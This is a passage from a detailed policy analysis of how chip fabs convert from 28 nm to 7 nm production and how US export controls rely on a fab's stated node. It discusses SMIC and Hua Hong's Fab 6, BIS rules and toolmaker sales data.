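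Perhaps half to two-thirds of a mature fab's tools remain usable at 7 nm. The fab also needs more etchers, deposition tools and cleaners for multipatterning, heated wafer holders for some implanters, and finer inspection. It may also have to upgrade scanners with poor overlay. Moving to 14 nm requires fewer changes. Double patterning can print both the fins and the wires of TSMC's 16 nm process, so a fab can learn to make fins before it has to master self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP).

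Learning to use the machines together can take longer than buying them. A change at one step can spoil another that comes weeks later. For instance, if a new etch recipe leaves the fins slightly narrower, they carry less current and may bend during cleaning. At one to one and a half days per mask layer, a wafer with 80 layers takes 80 to 120 days, so engineers can follow a change through to working chips only three or four times a year. They speed this up by running test wafers through just part of the process, but those wafers don't show how all the steps work together.

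A converted line also starts without products. Hua Hong Semiconductor, the listed arm of the Hua Hong foundry group, explained why in a May 2026 reply to the Shanghai Stock Exchange. Customers choose a node when they first define a chip, and they design the chip with the foundry's kit of rules and models for that process. A chip designed for one node can't simply move to a line running another, so the foundry has to persuade customers to design new chips.

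### Several nodes on one line

Each box of wafers has its own route through a fab, and factory software loads the right recipe when the box reaches a machine. Scanners swap masks in the same way. An etcher can process a box of 28 nm wafers and then a box of 14 nm wafers, provided engineers have tested it with both recipes. Some chambers have to stay with one process because metals or residues from another would contaminate the wafers. Frequent changeovers also waste time.

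Hua Hong runs 90 to 55 nm processes at its Fab 7 and 65 to 40 nm processes at its Fab 9, yet it told the exchange that a fab's node is fixed when the company first invests in it. It had a reason to present nodes as sharply separate, since it was trying to show that it would not compete with its parent's other foundries. But Huali Microelectronics, the company it was acquiring, started in 2010 with 65 nm technology from the Belgian research centre IMEC and later developed 55 and 40 nm processes. Hua Hong's point is stronger below 40 nm, where, it explained, deposition, etching and lithography all have to improve together.

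Capacity falls in a conversion because each wafer needs more passes through the machines. Suppose a line makes 40,000 wafers a month at 28 nm, and each wafer needs 40 exposures, ten of them on immersion scanners. At 7 nm, a wafer might need 80, with 40 on immersion scanners. The number of etches grows faster than the number of exposures. In a process like SMIC's N+3, two layers need SAQP, which adds six etches per layer, and about four need double patterning, which adds three per layer if the fab uses SADP. These 24 extra etches bring the total to 104 if every exposure otherwise has one.

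| Machines | Uses per wafer at 28 nm | Uses per wafer at 7 nm | Wafers a month the same machines can process at 7 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scanners | 40 | 80 | 20,000 |
| Etchers | 40 | 104 | 15,400 |
| Immersion scanners | 10 | 40 | 10,000 |

The scarcest machines limit output, so this line would keep only a quarter of its capacity. The fab could buy more immersion scanners, but the etchers would then limit it to 15,400 wafers, and new machines need floor space. The inputs are illustrative, and a fab with spare immersion scanners would lose less. A fab can also convert in stages and keep selling 28 nm chips while it learns the new process.

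### Conversions at Intel and TSMC

Intel's Fab 32 in Arizona opened in October 2007 to make 45 nm processors with planar transistors. Three years later, Intel announced that it would spend $6–8 billion to bring its 22 nm process, its first with fins, to four existing fabs including Fab 32, and to build a new development fab in Oregon. The first 22 nm processors went on sale in April 2012, 18 months after the announcement. Intel could move faster than a company that still had to invent the process, because its engineers in Oregon had already done most of the development and its other fabs copied the Oregon machines and recipes as exactly as possible.

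Converting a fab to a very different product can require mostly new equipment, as it did at Intel's fab in Dalian, China. The fab opened in 2010 to make 65 nm chipsets and cost about $2.5 billion. In October 2015, Intel announced that it would convert the fab to three-dimensional flash memory and might spend up to $5.5 billion. Reusing the building saved time, and production began in 2016.

TSMC added an older node to its site in Nanjing. The site opened in 2018 with a 16 nm line, and Evertiq's *China is beefing up its wafer capacity* lists it at 20,000 wafers a month. In 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, TSMC approved a 28 nm expansion of 40,000 wafers a month. AnandTech's *China's SMIC To Build a GigaFab for $8.87B* counts Nanjing among several foundry sites then adding mature capacity. The expansion gave the site both advanced and mature production, as US export rules define them.

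A company can also change a fab's planned node before it installs any machines. In November 2021, TSMC announced a fab in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, for 7 nm and 28 nm chips. Demand shifted, and TSMC equipped the site for 2 nm instead, with production starting in late 2025. TSMC had no export rule to evade, so even an honest statement of a planned node can be wrong within two years.

### SMIC's sites

SMIC began its move to FinFET transistors in existing fabs. Its two 300 mm fabs for 28 nm and coarser processes were also to handle 14 nm projects while the company built a separate $10 billion fab for advanced chips, according to AnandTech's *SMIC To Start 14nm Mass Production in H1 2019*. The older fabs had little room for this work, because SMIC was already using 94.1% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2018.

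SMIC moved slowly at first. It started selling 28 nm chips in 2015, and AnandTech's *SMIC Begins Volume Production of 14 nm FinFET Chips* includes a statement from SMIC's co-chief executives that 14 nm would bring in revenue from the fourth quarter of 2019. One of them, Liang Mong Song, had worked on advanced processes at TSMC and Samsung before joining SMIC in 2017. The next step took at most three years, since SMIC was selling 7 nm chips by 2022. TechInsights' *How SMIC joined the ranks of Intel, TSMC, and Samsung* notes that the last SMIC process its analysts had seen before the 7 nm chips was 14 nm. By then, SMIC already knew how to make fins. It also had foreign tools. *U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor* (Koc and Hawkins, 2024) cites unnamed people who said SMIC used machines from Applied Materials and Lam Research to make Huawei's 7 nm phone chip.

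There is much less evidence for SMIC's newer sites. *SMIC to launch four new 12-inch fabs after 2025* (Liang and Ke) reports that the company planned four 300 mm fabs in Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin and Shenzhen, all for chips at 28 nm and above. *SMIC to Build a New 28nm Fab in Shenzhen* (Shilov, 2021) had reported the same purpose for the Shenzhen fab when SMIC announced it. In the appendix to his November 2025 testimony, McGuire disputed this description for the Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin sites, writing that evidence suggests they are "actively pushing technology and production well below the 28nm threshold", but he did not give the evidence. McGuire, a former White House official, may know things he can't publish, but he was also arguing for tighter controls, so his statement is an informed allegation rather than proof.

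Advanced capacity costs more per wafer, so announced budgets allow a rough check on whether a fab is mature or advanced. The table compares the Shanghai site with three other projects. The figures for SMIC's advanced fab come from Handel Jones, an industry consultant whom AnandTech quoted before the fab had most of its equipment.

| Project | Stated node | Budget | Planned wafers a month | Budget per monthly wafer |
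|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Nanjing, first line | 16 nm | $3 billion | 20,000 | $150,000 |
| SMIC advanced fab, Shanghai | 14 to 7 nm | $10 billion | 70,000 | $143,000 |
| SMIC new site, Shanghai | 28 nm and above | $8.87 billion | 100,000 | $89,000 |
| TSMC Nanjing, expansion | 28 nm | $2.9 billion | 40,000 | $72,000 |

The new Shanghai site is clearly closer to the mature project than to the advanced ones, so SMIC seems to have planned it, at least at first, as the 28 nm fab it described. But the budget covers only the first round of equipment, and SMIC could later add what a small 7 nm line needs.

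Even a partial conversion would matter because the sites are so large. Evertiq lists planned capacity of 100,000 wafers a month at each of three SMIC sites in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin. McGuire calls the Beijing fab Jingcheng, but Evertiq places Jingcheng in another city. If SMIC converted a tenth of the three sites' combined capacity and kept a quarter of the converted output, as in the example above, it would gain 7,500 advanced wafers a month. China's reported total for 7 nm and 5 nm-class chips in early 2026 was below 20,000 wafers a month.

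### Hua Hong and the 2026 letters

The more detailed allegations concern Hua Hong Group's Fab 6 in Shanghai, which belongs to its Huali business. Reuters reported in March 2026 that Huali was preparing a 7 nm process there, in a story carried as Dawn's *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026). Four unnamed people described the work, and three of them said Huawei was collaborating on it. Other details had less support:

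- Two people said that Huali planned capacity for a few thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026.
- One person said that research began in 2025 with help from Chinese toolmakers, including SiCarrier, which Huawei backs.
- One person said that Biren, a Chinese designer of AI processors, was using the line to make prototypes.

Reuters could not determine how Huali developed the process, how efficient it was or which major toolmakers supplied the equipment. Hua Hong Group, Huali, Huawei, SiCarrier and Biren did not respond to its questions.

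In April, the US Commerce Department ordered several toolmakers to stop some shipments to Fab 6 and a second site, Fab 8a, according to two people quoted in *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*, a Reuters story in The Standard. The toolmakers reportedly included Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA. The department used "is-informed" letters, which impose a licence requirement on their recipients without the long process of writing a rule. Sources believed Fab 8a was still under construction, and it did not appear on Hua Hong's website.

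According to Reuters' sources, US officials believed that the two sites might make China's most sophisticated chips. The letters are evidence of that suspicion, but they don't prove that either site can make 7 nm chips. McGuire had listed Huali as developing a 7 nm fin process five months earlier, again without giving evidence. The department declined to comment, and neither Hua Hong nor the three toolmakers immediately responded. *US Orders Halt on Chip Equipment Shipments to China's No. 2 Chipmaker*, an updated version of the story, quotes Lin Jian of the Chinese foreign ministry as promising "concrete actions" to keep supply chains stable.

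Hua Hong's public statements are consistent with the allegation but don't confirm it. The group's website lists Fab 6 as a 28/22 nm site. When construction began in late 2016, the group planned for processes from 28 down to 14 nm and 40,000 wafers a month, so the design included a move to fins from the start. In a listing document carried by China Securities Journal (2023), the group described Huali as focused mainly on advanced logic. In its 2026 reply to the exchange, Hua Hong gave the node of its parent's other foundry business only as "below 40 nm", which could mean 28 nm or 7 nm.

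The company names are also confusing. Reuters attributes the 7 nm work to Huali Microelectronics, but the company of that name that Hua Hong Semiconductor acquired in 2026 makes 65/55 nm and 40 nm chips. Fab 6 belongs to a former subsidiary, Huali Integrated Circuit, which stayed with the state-owned parent. Hua Hong Semiconductor therefore counts only one 300 mm fab in Shanghai in its third-quarter results for 2026.

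This also weakens the circumstantial evidence from Hua Hong's fundraising. Reuters mentioned that the company planned to raise 7.56 billion yuan ($1.1 billion) alongside the acquisition, partly for upgrades and research at Huali. None of the money is for 7 nm. In its reply to the exchange, the company allocated 3.7 billion yuan to debt, working capital and fees, 2.5 billion to a line for finishing image sensors, 0.8 billion to renewing existing machines, and 0.6 billion to a process for power-management chips.

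Some of the image-sensor machines will come second-hand from Huali Integrated Circuit, which owns Fab 6 and originally paid about 560 million yuan for them. Hua Hong says the purchase will reduce routine dealings between the two companies, but it could also free space at Huali Integrated Circuit. The purchase also shows that sister companies can move tools between mature and more advanced sites for ordinary business reasons.

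Huali's reported target of 3,000 wafers a month is small for a fab of this size. At 40 immersion exposures per wafer, it would require 120,000 exposures a month. In the earlier example, that would be enough for 12,000 wafers at 28 nm, or 30% of Fab 6's planned capacity. Huali could therefore start a 7 nm line and still make 28 nm chips in most of the fab.

The letters probably affect much more than that line. One of Reuters' sources said US suppliers could lose billions of dollars in sales. At $150,000 per wafer of monthly capacity, even a line making 5,000 wafers a month would cost only $750 million, and a 7 nm line at twice that price would cost $1.5 billion. Losses in the billions would make sense if the two sites were also buying equipment for mature chips or planning a much bigger advanced line, but the outside evidence does not show which.

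### Telling a 28 nm fab from a convertible one

Every 28 nm fab is partly convertible, so it is more useful to ask whether a fab is preparing to convert. Scanner orders are poor evidence of this, at least for a fab's first advanced line. At ASML's record pace of 4,600 wafers a day, one immersion scanner could make the 120,000 monthly exposures in the Huali example. A real line would need several scanners to allow for breakdowns and test wafers, but a 28 nm fab would buy that many anyway. Large national purchases are more informative. The 90 immersion scanners that China bought in 2024 could support far more advanced production than it has, but they don't show which fabs are preparing for it.

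The mix of other tools is somewhat better evidence. In the example above, a 7 nm process needs about 30% more etching per exposure than a 28 nm process. An export officer who could see all of a fab's orders might notice the difference, but one who saw only a single supplier's sales would probably miss it. Equipment for fins is more specific evidence, since a planar 28 nm line has little reason to buy, for example, heated wafer holders for its implanters. But a fab can wait until its main equipment is in place, then buy such parts and fit them to existing machines.

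Buying better tools than 28 nm requires is also suspicious, since the extra precision costs money. Hua Hong told the exchange that making mature chips with an advanced process is uneconomical. But a fab that expects tighter export controls may buy the best tools it can still get, even if it has no plans for advanced chips. Mature fabs stockpile parts for the same reason, so a stockpile is weak evidence of advanced production. Huali Microelectronics, which makes nothing finer than 40 nm, held about 300 million yuan of spare parts at the end of 2025, roughly half its stock of raw materials, and gave possible trade friction as the reason.

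Inspection equipment is a clearer sign of advanced work. An order for several of the finest optical and electron-beam machines would be strong evidence of it, but their absence would prove little, because a fab can develop a 7 nm process without them and send samples to a laboratory elsewhere.

Masks are the most direct evidence of which process a fab is using. A 7 nm design may need about twice as many masks as a 28 nm design, and some of them have patterns that a planar process never uses, such as the cuts that divide long rows of fins. A fab also needs test masks before it can make its first test wafers, often a year or more before mass production. But large foundries, including SMIC, make many of their own masks, so no outside supplier sees the patterns. Purchases of mask-writing machines and blank masks, many of which come from Japan, are easier to observe but seldom show which fab will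 use the masks.

A customer's order is good evidence of how advanced a fab is when the chip is known. If Biren is making prototypes of an AI processor at Fab 6, as reported, Huali must have at least a working design kit and a trial process, but that report relies on one unnamed person. A customer's name alone is much weaker evidence. Huawei, for example, buys many mature chips for its phones and network equipment, so it has ordinary reasons to use a 28 nm fab.

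Changes in output can support the other signs. A fab that sells fewer 28 nm wafers while its machines stay busy may be using the machines for development, but it may also have switched to products with more process steps. Inspectors inside the fab could find out which by checking recipes and measuring wafers, if the fab did not hide them. Without that access, the strongest evidence is a finished chip examined under a microscope. It shows what a company can make, but not always which of its fabs made it. This evidence also comes late. SMIC may have been selling 7 nm chips for a year before TechInsights identified one.

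## How export rules use the node, and where that fails

Exporters have to decide whether they need a licence before they ship a machine, which is often years before anyone can examine a chip from the fab. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, handles this by defining an advanced chip and then restricting machines in three layers. Some types of machine need a licence for any buyer in China. A second group needs one for certain fabs, and any other machine needs one if it is going to a building that makes advanced chips.

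### The legal definition of an advanced chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) introduced the legal term "advanced-node integrated circuit" in an October 2023 rule. A chip counts as advanced if it meets any one of the tests for its type. The flash memory figure below comes from the House Select Committee on the CCP, and the figures for DRAM, a computer's main working memory, date from December 2024.

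| Chip type | Tests |
|---|---|
| Logic | Node of 16/14 nm or below, or non-planar transistors |
| Flash memory (NAND) | 128 or more layers |
| DRAM | Cell area below 0.0019 square micrometres, or more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre |

One of the two logic tests relies on a node name, and the other relies on a physical feature. Chips from SMIC's N+3 process count as advanced under the second test because they have fins, whatever SMIC calls the process.

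The Bureau of Industry and Security stopped using the node to define advanced DRAM. The old test was a half-pitch of 18 nm or less. The agency explained in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that memory makers could get around this by using more compact cells or stacking them, since both raise density without reducing the half-pitch. The old test also missed high-bandwidth memory.

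The agency said it did not intend the new thresholds to change the effect of the controls at the time, and the arithmetic fits. A common DRAM cell covers six times the square of the half-pitch, so at 18 nm:

6 × 18² = 1,944 square nanometres, or about 0.0019 square micrometres

Cells of that size would hold about 0.53 gigabits per square millimetre if they filled the whole chip. The density threshold is a little over half of that, which leaves room for the circuits around the cells. A stack of eight dies exceeds the threshold if each die holds more than 0.036 gigabits per square millimetre, which even old memory processes can achieve. The Bureau of Industry and Security amended the December rule six weeks later in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), so the DRAM thresholds may have changed.

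### Three layers of control

The Commerce Control List gives each type of restricted item a number, and numbers that start with 3B cover equipment for making and testing chips. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, contains the current list.

The first layer of controls covers most of category 3B001. An exporter needs a licence to send these machines to any buyer in Macau or in a group of arms-embargoed countries that includes China, regardless of the buyer's stated node. The list includes EUV scanners, the best immersion scanners, and the selective etchers that make stacked transistors. The House Select Committee counts over three dozen types of tool under these countrywide controls and describes them as used only for advanced production.

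The second layer consists of categories 3B993 and 3B994, which the agency added in December 2024. Many of the entries in 3B993 are looser versions of entries in 3B001:

| Machine | 3B001 | 3B993 |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners | Overlay of 1.50 nm or less | Overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm |
| Plasma etchers with pulsed power | Gas valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds; at least 20 temperature zones | Under 500 milliseconds; at least 10 zones |
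| Deposition of silicon-carbon films in narrow gaps | Openings under 35 nm; pitch under 45 nm | Openings under 70 nm; pitch under 100 nm |
| Deposition of insulators for memory in deep holes | Depth over 200 times the width | Depth over 50 times the width |

The second column of limits reaches well into mature production. A pitch of just under 100 nm, for example, is coarser than the tightest wire pitch in TSMC's 28 nm process. Category 3B993 also includes inspection machines that can find defects of 21 nm or smaller. Category 3B994 covers many implanters, including those with a beam current between 1 microampere and 5 milliamperes and an energy between 5 and 300 kiloelectronvolts. These ranges include implanters that a 28 nm fab would use every day. The category also covers optical measuring machines with software for non-planar transistors, which a planar fab would not need.

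The restrictions on this second layer apply mainly to fabs marked Footnote 5 on the Entity List. Torres Trade Law's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access to Semiconductor Technology* counts sixteen such entries in December 2024, nine of them new to the list. For these fabs, the rule also covers many machines made outside the United States. A foreign machine can be covered if it contains a single chip made with US tools, and the agency tells exporters to presume that any chip was made with them.

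That would cover almost every modern machine, but the rule exempts exports from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. ASML therefore doesn't need a US licence under this rule to ship a 3B993 scanner from the Netherlands to a Footnote 5 fab, but it would need one to ship the same scanner from Malaysia.

The third layer is section 744.23 of the regulations, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. It covers any item under US jurisdiction, including an ordinary furnace or a spare valve. The exporter needs a licence if it knows that the item will help develop or make chips at a facility in China that produces advanced-node chips, even if the item has nothing to do with the advanced-node chips. This part of the section excludes Footnote 5 fabs only because the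 Entity List already imposes a licence requirement on them.

The agency starts from a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned fabs and of approval for fabs owned by companies from the United States or partner countries. If an unrestricted foreign machine could do the same job, the agency decides case by case.

"Facility" means a building, so a company with an advanced fab and a mature fab in separate buildings on one site has two facilities. It can still buy ordinary tools for the mature one unless it is on the Entity List. If the buildings are connected so that chips in production can pass between them, the exporter has to treat both as advanced. An exporter that believes one of them makes only mature chips can ask the agency for an advisory opinion.

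A physical link between buildings is easier to check than what happens inside them, but it is an imperfect test. A company could truck half-finished wafers between unconnected buildings, making the coarse layers in one and the fine layers in the other. Under the wording of section 744.23, both buildings would probably count as places where advanced production occurs, but the exporter would have no connecting bridge as a warning sign.

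### When the seller does not know the node

Section 744.23 has a separate rule for exporters that know a fab in China makes chips but not whether the chips are advanced. They need a licence to supply it with any chipmaking equipment, materials, software or technology in category 3 of the control list, including the basic tools in category 3B991, which otherwise need no licence for most Chinese buyers. The rule does not cover general industrial goods such as ordinary pumps.

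A toolmaker therefore can't sell without a licence just because it hasn't asked whether the fab is mature. It needs some reason to believe that the fab is mature, and the easiest one to get is the fab's own statement. The stated node matters legally because a convincing claim of "28 nm" can remove the need for a licence.

The statement is not enough if other facts contradict it. "Knowledge" in these rules includes having reason to know, and the Bureau of Industry and Security publishes a list of warning signs, called red flags, that an exporter has to resolve before shipping. It added eight in December 2024. One is a mismatch between the fab and the order, such as a supposedly mature fab asking for equipment designed for advanced chips. Another is a distributor with no factory ordering a machine that the maker would normally customise and install for the final user.

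The agency can also decide the question itself by sending an "is-informed" letter, like those about Hua Hong's sites. To do so, it only needs to find an unacceptable risk of diversion. An exporter that already had reason to know is not excused because it received no letter.

### One scanner, two Chinese fabs

How US export rules treat ASML's NXT:1980Di scanner can depend heavily on the buyer. The rules classify scanners like it by resolution and by single-machine overlay, the error when one scanner aligns a new pattern to one it printed earlier. They define resolution by the half-pitch formula, with k1 set to its theoretical minimum of 0.25. ASML's immersion scanners all have a calculated resolution of 35.7 nm, below the legal limit of 45 nm, while the best dry scanners are above it at 51.9 nm. The resolution test therefore separates immersion from dry scanners but can't distinguish one ASML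 immersion model from another.

Overlay determines which export category these ASML scanners fall into. The NXT:2000i has a single-machine overlay of 1.4 nm, which puts it in 3B001. The 1980Di, at 1.6 nm, is 0.1 nm over the limit for that category and belongs in 3B993. The older 1965Ci, at 2.5 nm, is over the upper limit of 3B993 by the same margin. These differences are small compared with what a fab can gain through upgrades and careful correction. ASML has demonstrated 1.2 nm on the 1980Di, which would meet the 3B001 limit.

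The control list also covers some upgrades. One entry in 3B001 applies to items that bring an immersion scanner's overlay to 1.5 nm or less, but only if they also improve its resolution. Read literally, that entry would not cover a better wafer stage, because the legal formula for resolution depends only on wavelength and aperture. The stage could still count as a specially designed component if it was made for a scanner in 3B001. An entry in 3B993 covers items that raise a controlled scanner's throughput by more than 1%.

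The October 2023 rule already used two overlay bands, with the 1980Di in the second. US rules normally cover a foreign-made machine only if its controlled US content exceeds a set share of its value. The agency reduced that share to zero for the second band, so one US component was enough to bring a machine under the rules. According to the House Select Committee, the licence requirement applied only to a select group of advanced fabs, such as SMIC South, the Shanghai business with SMIC's 7 nm lines.

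In late 2023 the Dutch government instead restricted exports to China of the 2000i, 2050i and 2100i, but not the 1980i series. For several months, ASML could therefore sell a 1980Di to a Chinese 28 nm fab without Dutch or US permission under these scanner rules, but needed a US licence to send an identical machine to SMIC South.

In September 2024, the Netherlands extended its own licence requirement to ASML's 1970i and 1980i scanners. ASML has since needed Dutch permission to sell them to both mature and advanced fabs, but the government can approve one buyer and refuse another. A year later, the House Select Committee still described these scanners as barred only from certain Chinese companies. The United States moved its own control on the second overlay band to 3B993 in December 2024.

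A 28 nm fab has an ordinary use for a 1980Di. That is a reasonable argument for treating the two fabs differently, but only if the scanner stays in a 28 nm fab and the fab keeps making 28 nm chips.

### Five ways a stated node can mislead

#### A false declaration

If a fab claims to make 28 nm chips but actually makes 7 nm chips, section 744.23 covers it in full, because the rule depends on what the building produces. However, the seller breaks the rule only if it knew or had reason to know that the fab was making 7 nm chips.

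Node-agnostic tools let a careful fab avoid the obvious red flag of ordering equipment designed specifically for advanced chips. In its 2023 replies to public comments, the agency addressed this worry by saying that equipment exporters usually have staff on site who help run the machines. It added that some licences require Chinese import certificates, which help officials spot diversion.

A supplier's on-site staff can learn a lot about what a fab makes, depending on the machine. An engineer who adjusts an etcher to cut fins knows that the fab is not making planar transistors, but an engineer who services a furnace or a polisher for the upper wiring may see nothing that distinguishes 28 nm from 7 nm. The fab can also change its recipes after the staff leave, and no supplier sees what the fab orders from other suppliers.

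#### A true declaration followed by conversion

A fab can truthfully say that it makes 28 nm chips and start making 7 nm chips three years later. US rules define an in-country transfer as "a change in end use or end user" within the same foreign country, so using a machine for a new purpose can count as a transfer even if the machine stays in place. If the machine is under US jurisdiction, the fab needs a licence before making that change.

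This formally closes the gap, but it relies on a Chinese fab to apply for a licence, and the fab has little reason to do so because the agency would presume denial. The original seller has done nothing wrong, and the fab already has the machines by the time the seller learns of the change and must stop supplying parts and service without a licence. A request to service a machine that a third party has altered for more advanced work is also a red flag.

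The early stage of a conversion is also hard to classify. Section 744.23 applies to buildings where "production" of advanced chips occurs, but US export rules count prototypes and pilot runs as development. So a 28 nm fab with a small experimental 7 nm line might not yet be an advanced facility. The agency's letters suit this stage better because they can be based on the risk of future diversion.

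The rules do contain a model for closer monitoring. In December 2024, the agency created a licence exception for listed fabs that do not currently make advanced chips. An exporter that uses it must:

- notify the agency 45 days before it ships anything;
- report the installation of equipment within 30 days;
- confirm each year that the equipment is not making advanced chips;
- report within one business day if it learns that this has changed.

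The exception excludes tools in 3B993 and 3B994. Initially, only one entity qualified for it, and the agency expected 306 shipping notices a year. These reporting duties don't apply to sales of the same machines to an unlisted mature fab, even though it could convert to advanced production just as easily.

#### A move within one company

A company may order an etcher for its mature fab and later move it to its advanced fab. The company is the same, but the end use has changed, so the move is an in-country transfer and needs a licence. If the advanced fab is on the Entity List under its own name, the end user has also changed.

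The agency makes an exception for storage. Moving a machine from a warehouse to a fab is not a transfer if that fab was already the intended user when the machine left the exporting country. This is sensible, since fabs often buy equipment before their buildings are ready, but the legality of a later move can then depend on who was listed as the intended user on the original paperwork.

The seller may find out about the move because its engineers are usually needed to dismantle a large machine, set it up again and check that it works as before. However, Chinese fabs already use independent engineers to upgrade scanners, and those engineers could also move them. If the fab later asks the seller for service, the seller's engineers may discover the new address. Uncertainty about whether a machine had the licences it needed is another of the 2024 red flags, and the seller must resolve it before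 helping.

A commenter on the 2022 rules warned that Chinese foundries might resell whole production lines to makers of military products and doubted that Washington could control equipment after delivery. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that such transfers already needed permission and that it was looking for ways to strengthen its checks. The reply did not establish that the bureau could enforce this requirement in practice.

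#### A newly formed affiliate

A new company has no record of making advanced chips and is not on the Entity List. Section 744.23 still applies to its buildings, but a toolmaker selling to it has little past production to examine. If the company says it will make 28 nm chips, the toolmaker may have no better information.

Two of the 2024 red flags cover this situation. One is that a new customer has some of the same senior managers or leading engineers as a listed company. The other is that a new customer requests a machine or service that the supplier designed or modified for a customer now on the list. Toolmakers are well placed to notice both because they work closely with fab engineers and keep records of how they configured each machine.

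In September 2025, the agency also extended Entity List restrictions automatically to any company at least 50% owned by a listed one, though it suspended this rule for a year that November. The rule would cover a listed company's ordinary subsidiaries but not its sister companies. The House Select Committee says three Shenzhen chipmakers, PXW, PST and SwaySure, belong to the same city-owned investment company and have links to Huawei. The United States listed PXW in December 2022 but the other two only in December 2024. Because PXW did not own them, its listing would not have extended to them under the 50% rule.

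PST and SwaySure were both among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five major toolmakers in 2022–2024. That doesn't show that the toolmakers knew of any advanced production, and the committee did not accuse them of breaking the law. But both companies were large customers whose ownership could be traced.

#### A fab with both kinds of line

The rule is strictest when one building contains both a 28 nm line and a 7 nm line in production. The whole building counts as an advanced facility, so the exporter needs a licence even for a tool that will work only on 28 nm wafers.

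Applying the rule to whole buildings avoids having to track which wafers each machine processes. It also encourages a company to put its advanced line in a separate building, so that the mature one stays eligible for ordinary tools. The seller can usually see whether buildings are connected, but it can't easily see a small advanced line inside a large mature fab if its own machines are elsewhere in the building.

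### What toolmakers sold to restricted and substitute buyers

In October 2025, the House Select Committee published sales data from the five leading toolmakers. The committee counts a buyer as "restricted" if it is on at least one of three US lists: the Entity List, a list that bars certain investments, and the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies. Only the Entity List directly restricts exports, so a sale to a "restricted" buyer may have been legal and may not have needed a licence.

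In 2024, the three US toolmakers together sold $786 million of equipment to buyers that were already restricted. Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion. The US companies' sales to restricted buyers had fallen 56% since 2022, while the combined sales of the other two had more than tripled. The committee attributes the difference to US controls that mostly do not bind Dutch and Japanese companies.

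The figures are much higher when they include buyers that the United States restricted later. Two of the US companies got 2% of their worldwide revenue in 2024 from buyers that were already restricted, but 20% from buyers that were restricted by February 2025. For ASML and Tokyo Electron, the corresponding shares were 9% and 19%.

Lam Research's sales show the change most clearly. The committee gives the company's revenue from each group as a share of its Chinese revenue, from which the amounts in dollars follow approximately:

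| Lam's customers in China | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Already restricted at the time of sale | $1.3 billion (29%) | $0.4 billion (7%) |
| Restricted later, by February 2025 | $0.4 billion (10%) | $3.3 billion (52%) |
| Not restricted by February 2025 | $2.7 billion (61%) | $2.6 billion (41%) |

Sales to the first group fell by roughly $0.9 billion, while sales to the second rose by almost $3 billion. Sales to everyone else hardly changed. The committee suggests that Lam may have redirected sales from restricted fabs to others that were taking over the same role. The timing fits, but part of the rise may have a simpler explanation. New fabs buy most of their equipment in the first few years, and several were being fitted out at once. The data does not show which machines went into advanced lines.

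Either way, Washington restricted many of these buyers after they had made large purchases. A listing can stop further shipments and cut off service, but it does not recover machines already installed.

Listing a company did not always stop US sales either. SMIC's listing in December 2020 applied the presumption of denial only to tools "uniquely required" at 10 nm and below. By the end of 2024, two toolmakers had submitted 262 licence applications for SMIC and its affiliates. The agency approved 149 and denied 27, with the rest pending or returned without a decision. The committee thinks the approved tools were very likely not advanced. But a node-agnostic tool is by definition not uniquely required for an advanced node, so a fab could receive one under this policy and use it for 7 nm chips in breach of the licence conditions.

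### The case for controls based on the node

The agency has defended this design as a "scalpel", meant to slow China's military use of advanced chips while interfering as little as possible with other trade. The five toolmakers earned $38 billion from China in 2024, or 39% of their revenue, and about $5 billion of that came from buyers that were already restricted. Most of the sales were to fabs that could lawfully buy the equipment, and a countrywide ban on node-agnostic tools would affect those fabs whether or not they planned to convert to advanced production.

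The design also makes it easier to work with allies. Companies warned the agency in 2023 that broad US controls would lead foreign manufacturers to remove American parts from their machines. Exempting countries such as the Netherlands and Japan from some US rules lets them apply their own laws instead, and both have adopted countrywide controls on the most advanced tools. But this also means that the same fab can face different restrictions depending on the supplier's country. According to the House Select Committee, no ally has matched the US restrictions on supplying all tools and services to listed fabs.

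The committee criticizes this approach, but its report also contains evidence that the controls have worked to some extent. The committee found that China's capacity for advanced logic had grown little since SMIC's listing in 2020 and the broader controls of 2022, while its share of the less advanced chip market kept rising. US officials estimated that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025, but one outside analysis estimated that it would make 800,000 with the help of stockpiled foreign-made parts.

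The contrast between advanced and mature capacity is useful because both parts of the industry had heavy state support. But it does not isolate the effect of controls on particular fabs, because China also lacked EUV scanners, and that lack would have held back advanced production even if SMIC had been free to buy every other machine. The fall in US toolmakers' sales to restricted buyers is more direct evidence that listing a fab limits what it can buy, since none of those companies makes EUV scanners.

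## Controls keyed to the tool, the company or the country

When a fab orders a node-agnostic machine, nobody outside the company can be sure what the machine will be making in three years. Four proposals would tie the licence to how well the tool performs, whether China can make it, what size of wafer it takes, or who owns the fab, instead of relying on the fab's own statement about how it will use the tool. Each would also stop some lawful production of mature chips.

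A stated node can be misleading because of a false declaration, a later conversion, a move within one company, a new affiliate, or a fab with both mature and advanced lines.

| Control | Shared tools it catches | Lawful mature production it stops | Failures it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability limit on scanners | Immersion scanners above the limit | New 28 nm lines, if the limit covers all immersion scanners | All five, for the scanners it covers |
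| China-wide ban on chokepoint tools | Immersion scanners, plus other tools that China cannot yet match | New 28 nm lines, plus any that need another listed tool | All five, for listed tools |
| China-wide ban on 300 mm tools | Nearly everything in a 28 nm fab | New lines from about 90 nm down | All five, for new tools |
| Designation of whole companies | Every tool, down to furnaces and spare parts | Expansion and upkeep of the company's mature fabs | False declarations, conversions, internal moves and mixed fabs, at named companies |

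### Limits on what a scanner can do

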